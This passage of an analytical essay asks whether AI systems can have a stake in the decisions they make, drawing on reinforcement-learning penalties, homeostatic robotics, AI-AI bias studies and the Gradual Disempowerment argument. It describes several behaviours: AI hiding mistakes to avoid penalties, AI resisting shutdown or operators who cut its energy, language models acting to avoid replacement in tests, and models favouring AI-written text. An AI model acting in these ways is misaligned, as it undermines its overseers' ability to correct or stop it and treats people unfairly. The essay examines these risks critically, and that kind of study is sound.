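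Making officials share the public's position would help with only some of these problems. If Australian ministers had lived on irregular wages and benefits, they might have understood income averaging sooner, but their lawyers had already told them it might be unlawful. A WISeR reviewer enrolled in Medicare would still work for a company that profits from refusals. An Albanian engineer who drives on badly built roads might still accept a bribe worth more to him than a smoother road.

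In most of these cases, independent checks would help more than giving decision makers a personal stake, and they need not be expensive. Australian officials could have taken 1,000 people whose fortnightly earnings they already knew, averaged those earnings and counted the resulting false debts. Officials who were not poor themselves could have run this test, but someone outside the programme would have needed the power to demand it and publish the result.

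Even then, a good result would not settle who should be in charge. Abiri makes this point about AI in general, although by "legitimacy" he means public acceptance, not the right to rule. He argues that a system can perform well and still provoke resistance if people don't recognise the authority of those who set its rules, citing social media companies as an example. The right to rule raises a similar problem. If Diella eventually chooses the best bid every time, Albanians will get better roads for their money, but they will still need to decide, through people they can vote out, whether to spend it on roads or hospitals.

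## Whether an AI system can have something at stake

Answerability is the easiest of the four kinds of stake to give an AI system, at least in part. People can ask a program for its reasons, test it, retrain it and switch it off. They can also subject it to rules. A legislature can forbid benefits software to disclose medical records, just as it forbids human clerks to. But Locke's argument for making lawmakers live under their own laws works only if a bad law can leave them worse off, and it isn't clear that anything can leave a program worse off.

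An AI system can be exposed to the outcome of a decision without clearly having anything at stake. Suppose a system rations electricity during a shortage, and the possible cuts include its own data centre. Its decision could stop it from running, just as it could leave a household without heating. Being cold is bad for the household, but a program that stops running may be no more harmed than a calculator with a flat battery. A private interest also seems to require that something can be good or bad for the system, though a program can favour one side without gaining anything.

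### Penalties the system may not mind

Developers already train AI systems with what they call rewards and penalties. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores a system's outputs and adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If benefits software loses one point for each wrongful approval or wrongful refusal, it will lose the fewest points by refusing everyone whose chance of being eligible is below 50%. If the developers raise the penalty for a wrongful refusal to three points, it should refuse only people whose chance is below 25%.

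The new penalty protects eligible applicants much better. But the points are numbers that the training program uses to adjust the software, and we have no more reason to think the software minds losing them than to think a chess program minds losing its queen. A clerk who faces a $300 fine is careful because she wants to keep the money. The penalty on the software can lead to similarly careful decisions without putting the software in anything like the position of an applicant who can't pay the rent.

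Margaret Crable warns in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article for the University of Southern California, that the threat of shutdown could also give a system an incentive to evade detection. The system wouldn't need to feel fear, because if training deducts points only for mistakes that reviewers find, hiding a mistake scores as well as avoiding it. Retraining is even less like a punishment than shutdown is, since it resembles correcting a faulty form more than fining the clerk who filled it in.

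Governments can instead penalise the company that runs the system. Suppose a company must pay $20,000 for every wrongful refusal, and its software wrongly refuses 3 in every 1,000 applicants. It would owe $6 million a year on 100,000 applications. Cutting the error rate to 1 in 1,000 would save $4 million a year, which would justify spending $1 million on better software. If the law also requires insurance, the insurer has a reason to test the software before setting a price, and can pay the victims if the company goes bankrupt.

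This stake belongs to the company, and it helps only if the law sets the penalties well. A company that pays for wrongful refusals but not for wrongful approvals has a reason to approve nearly everyone. Like the trustee who must repay losses out of his own pocket, the company's owners have a reason to do the job properly even though they don't share the fortunes of the people they serve.

### Machines with something to keep in balance

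Some neuroscientists want to give machines something to lose. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, note that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without specifying whose goals they are. Living things have their own goal of staying alive, which they pursue through homeostasis, keeping the body's state within the limits needed for survival. On this account, feelings are the mental expression of that state. An animal feels hunger, for example, when its energy is running low.

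Man and Damasio propose building machines on the same principle, with self-preservation as a "meta-goal" and bodies that draw on advances in soft robotics, such as a soft electronic skin that could register damage. They think such machines might come to care about what they do and would cope better with changing surroundings. Today's robots do not represent their internal state in a way that would let them "experience that state in a mental space," according to a passage quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019).

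Crable describes a version in which the AI treats certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health". Bad actions would upset their balance and good actions would restore it. Damasio has received a US patent for the idea. But if a designer simply makes a "health" number fall whenever the system insults a customer, the number is just another penalty.

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) uses a stricter definition of vulnerability. A machine is vulnerable if its state affects its ability to maintain that state, so that "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". A robot whose battery is so low that it can barely crawl to the charger is vulnerable in this sense. The definition describes how the robot works and leaves open whether it feels anything.

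In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) base a theory of empathy on this kind of vulnerability. They argue that most work on artificial empathy trains machines to recognise emotions and respond suitably without giving them feelings, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour. They conclude that "artificially vulnerable, fully empathic AI" is necessary to protect people. In Crable's article, Damasio says an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

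The comparison with sociopaths is only partly fair. A human sociopath harms people because he wants things for himself and doesn't care what happens to other people. A program that feels nothing also lacks sympathy, but it may not have selfish motives. Giving it needs of its own could add those motives, making it more like a sociopath.

### What vulnerable agents did

The idea has so far produced mainly simulations. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, modelled an experiment in which one capuchin monkey can share food with another through a mesh. In the simulation, an agent called the Possessor has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to a second agent, the Partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of falling to low at each step unless the agent is fed. A run ends if either agent has low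 energy for ten steps in a row.

Training rewards the Possessor for reducing its "drive", a measure of how far it is from the state it should be in. Its drive is about 3.00 when its energy is low and 0.05 when its energy is high. If its own energy is high, passing food on carries a 10% risk of losing 2.95, or about 0.3 on average, and gains it nothing. The Possessor therefore almost never shared. It did no better when Yoshida and Man let it observe the Partner's energy. It began to share reliably only when they added half of the Partner's drive to its own:

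total drive = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

Feeding a hungry Partner then reduced the Possessor's total drive by about 1.5, far more than the 0.3 at risk. A Possessor that could also see the Partner's energy learned to pass food when the Partner most needed it, while one without that information passed food constantly.

The same pattern appeared when the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions and when two agents moved around a field where accidents sometimes left them unable to move. In another version of the row experiment, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from an outward "expression". The pair survived for about 2,800 steps with both the inference and the shared drive, but only about 350 with the inference alone.

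So making an agent vulnerable did not by itself help the agent that depended on it, and neither did knowledge of the other's need. If the Partner starved, the run ended for the Possessor too, but the Possessor's reward formula did not count that as a loss. Only the 0.5 that the researchers added helped the Partner.

The experiments did not include a Possessor that had no needs but still gained from the Partner's welfare. It would have had no reason to withhold food, because the only drawback of sharing was the risk to its own energy. Rousseau's imaginary lawgiver, whose happiness did not depend on ours, could therefore have shared the food. The experiments give little support to the claim that empathic AI *must* be vulnerable.

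Having needs did help in one way, by letting the Possessor learn to read the Partner's expression. It first matched its own expressions to its own energy, much as people use their own experience of hunger to recognise it in others. This worked because both agents produced expressions by the same mechanism, so a machine will learn very little about a tenant's fear of eviction from its own experience of a low battery.

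### A reason to protect itself

A machine with something to lose also has a reason to protect itself at our expense. In Yoshida and Man's formula, the Possessor's own energy counts twice as much as the Partner's. If both were low on energy with only one meal between them, the total drive would fall by 2.95 if the Possessor ate it and by about 1.5 if the Possessor gave it to the Partner. In a power shortage, an AI system that needed electricity in this way would have a reason to cut off a hospital rather than its own data centre, a conflict of interest for which we would disqualify a human official.

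The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose paper Man and Damasio cite, argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an AI system some reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Making survival a goal in its own right would strengthen that reason. The machine's stake would then conflict with its answerability to people, who control it partly by being able to switch it off.

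Homeostasis offers a partial defence. In the row experiment, both too much and too little energy counted as departures from the ideal, so an agent with enough had no reason to hoard. A machine with such limited needs might be safer than one that always sought more, but it would still have a reason to resist an operator who planned to cut its energy supply.

In some tests language models have acted to avoid shutdown or replacement, though how often varies greatly with the model and its instructions. This behaviour doesn't prove that they have something at stake, because a model trained on human writing has processed many stories about characters who don't want to die, and could produce similar behaviour even if nothing were bad for it. A lack of avoidance isn't proof that nothing is at stake either, since a patient who is awake but paralysed during surgery does nothing to avoid the knife and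 is certainly harmed by it.

The dispute over AI welfare is partly about whether AI systems can have something at stake. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, as a precaution in case the models could be harmed. The same month Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued that companies should avoid building AI that even seems conscious. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, published in January 2026, still treated Claude's moral status as uncertain. One can accept either policy without believing that today's models have interests, so neither is much evidence that a model has something at stake, as we do, when its existence is threatened.

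A machine that could suffer might meet Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's condition that a robot judge must also be a possible defendant. But we would have made it able to suffer partly so that we could threaten it, and we would then owe it protection from the people making the threats. The 2023 review *Artificial consciousness* discusses Man and Damasio's proposal alongside a call for a moratorium until 2050 because a conscious machine might suffer.

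### Favouring one's own without gaining by it

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems are impartial between people and machines, as one might expect if present systems have no interests. It used adverts for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and summaries of 250 films, all written by people. Five language models wrote their own versions. For the adverts, GPT-4 first reduced each human text to a list of features, so that the models worked from the same facts without copying the style. The models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, seeing each pair of texts in both orders.

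A preference for AI text could just mean that the AI text was better, so the researchers asked 13 research assistants to choose between the same kinds of pairs without knowing who had written what.

| AI-written text | People chose it | Models chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverts by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Abstracts by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Adverts by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
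| Abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The models chose AI text more often than people did in every row but the last. Only six people judged each kind of text, and their taste is an imperfect measure of quality. Still, chance or slightly better writing can hardly explain the gap for adverts.

The models don't seem to have favoured their own text in particular. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 of their choices. After allowing for how appealing each model's writing was to all five, and how often each chose AI text in general, he found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. The true figure could plausibly lie between 0.8 points less often and 4.6 points more. All five models chose GPT-4's adverts between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin has a business interest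 in the answer, since he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the underlying counts are public. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

Later research on self-preference is mixed. Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), found that models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones by people, even after accounting for quality, and that this preference was stronger in larger models. That comparison can't separate a preference for a model's own writing from a preference for AI writing in general. In another study that Żatuchin reviews, 20 models judged pairs of equal quality, and eight favoured their own text while nine marked it down. A further study suggests that self-preference arises because models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it.

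A model gains nothing when a shopper buys the product with the AI-written advert. Its preference for that advert is more like that of the German spectators who favoured people with the same starting amount as themselves, although the spectators' own pay was fixed. The model's preference shows that a decision maker with no stake can still be partial.

Other people do gain from the models' preference. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", where people might have to pay for a good language model just to be treated fairly by someone else's. If Albania's Diella ever evaluates bids, a building firm that writes its own proposal could lose to one that used a chatbot. Rewriting every bid in the same style before comparing them might help, since Żatuchin mentions a study in which this cut models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half.

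### Rulers who need the people they rule

Rulers can also acquire a stake in other people's welfare by needing them. Hobbes's king looked after his subjects because he could not be rich if they were poor. Jan Kulveit, who worked on the study of AI-written text, thinks AI could remove this kind of stake from human governments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out an argument that goes roughly like this:

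1. States need people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and obey most laws without being forced to.
2. This gives even selfish rulers a reason to educate people, keep order and grant some political rights.
3. AI could do much of the work and the policing, and taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages.
4. Rulers would then lose much of their reason to serve the public, even if elections continued.

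The first step is true of modern states. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and even a dictator needs human guards, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think competition will drive the third step, because a state that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will fall behind its rivals. They don't assume that any AI system seizes power or wants to.

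In Gauthier's bargain, the landowner who could produce nearly as much alone offered the village much worse terms. Citizens whose work nobody needed would be in the village's position, and if they also could no longer strike or rebel, they would come close to Hume's powerless creatures. On Locke's view, they would keep all their rights but lose one of the main ways to make rulers respect those rights.

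Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These states don't have to bargain with taxpayers, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. The evidence is mixed, however. Riad al Khouri (2008), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that oil money had made repression less necessary in the Gulf and that democratic practices could develop there, as in Kuwait. But in May 2024 Kuwait's emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Norway has stayed democratic despite its great oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they are already in place when it arrives.

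*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. A government funded by the tax would also no longer depend on its citizens' wages, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The tax would protect citizens better if the law required the government to pay the proceeds directly to them, and if they could still remove a government that tried to change that law.

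The main reply is that some people would stay in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may lose their incentive to serve citizens, but points out that people would still own the companies and could tax whatever AI systems earned. If AI does what its developers intend, presidents and chief executives could ask it whether they were about to lose control, and stop if so. The piece guesses that all of humanity losing power this way is about ten times less likely than a small group taking nearly all of it, or than a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people intend.

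This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but an ordinary citizen would be just as powerless if a few dozen people stayed in control. Those people could still fall ill or go to prison, so they would be vulnerable in a way that no program is, but they would need the rest of us no more than a program does. They might also lose control. In Robert Wiblin's interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, such people are compared to kings who once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

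Giving machines a stake could make this worse. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader doubted that societies would give AI systems strong property rights before being confident that the systems shared human values. A co-author replied that this was the reader's most important assumption and would probably be the first to fail. A machine that could really be harmed would have a much stronger claim to such rights.

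In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario leaves out conflict. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist, sometimes before the danger arrives, and he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major upheaval. History supports him. But strikes work because employers need workers, so his argument gives more hope of resistance before AI replaces people's labour than after.

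Some people would not resist. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett compares humanity's possible decline with that of the aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution without most people thinking this was bad. The comparison works best for aristocrats in countries such as Britain, who kept much of their property and the protection of the courts. After 1917, Russian aristocrats lost their land and often their lives, because the new rulers had no use for them.
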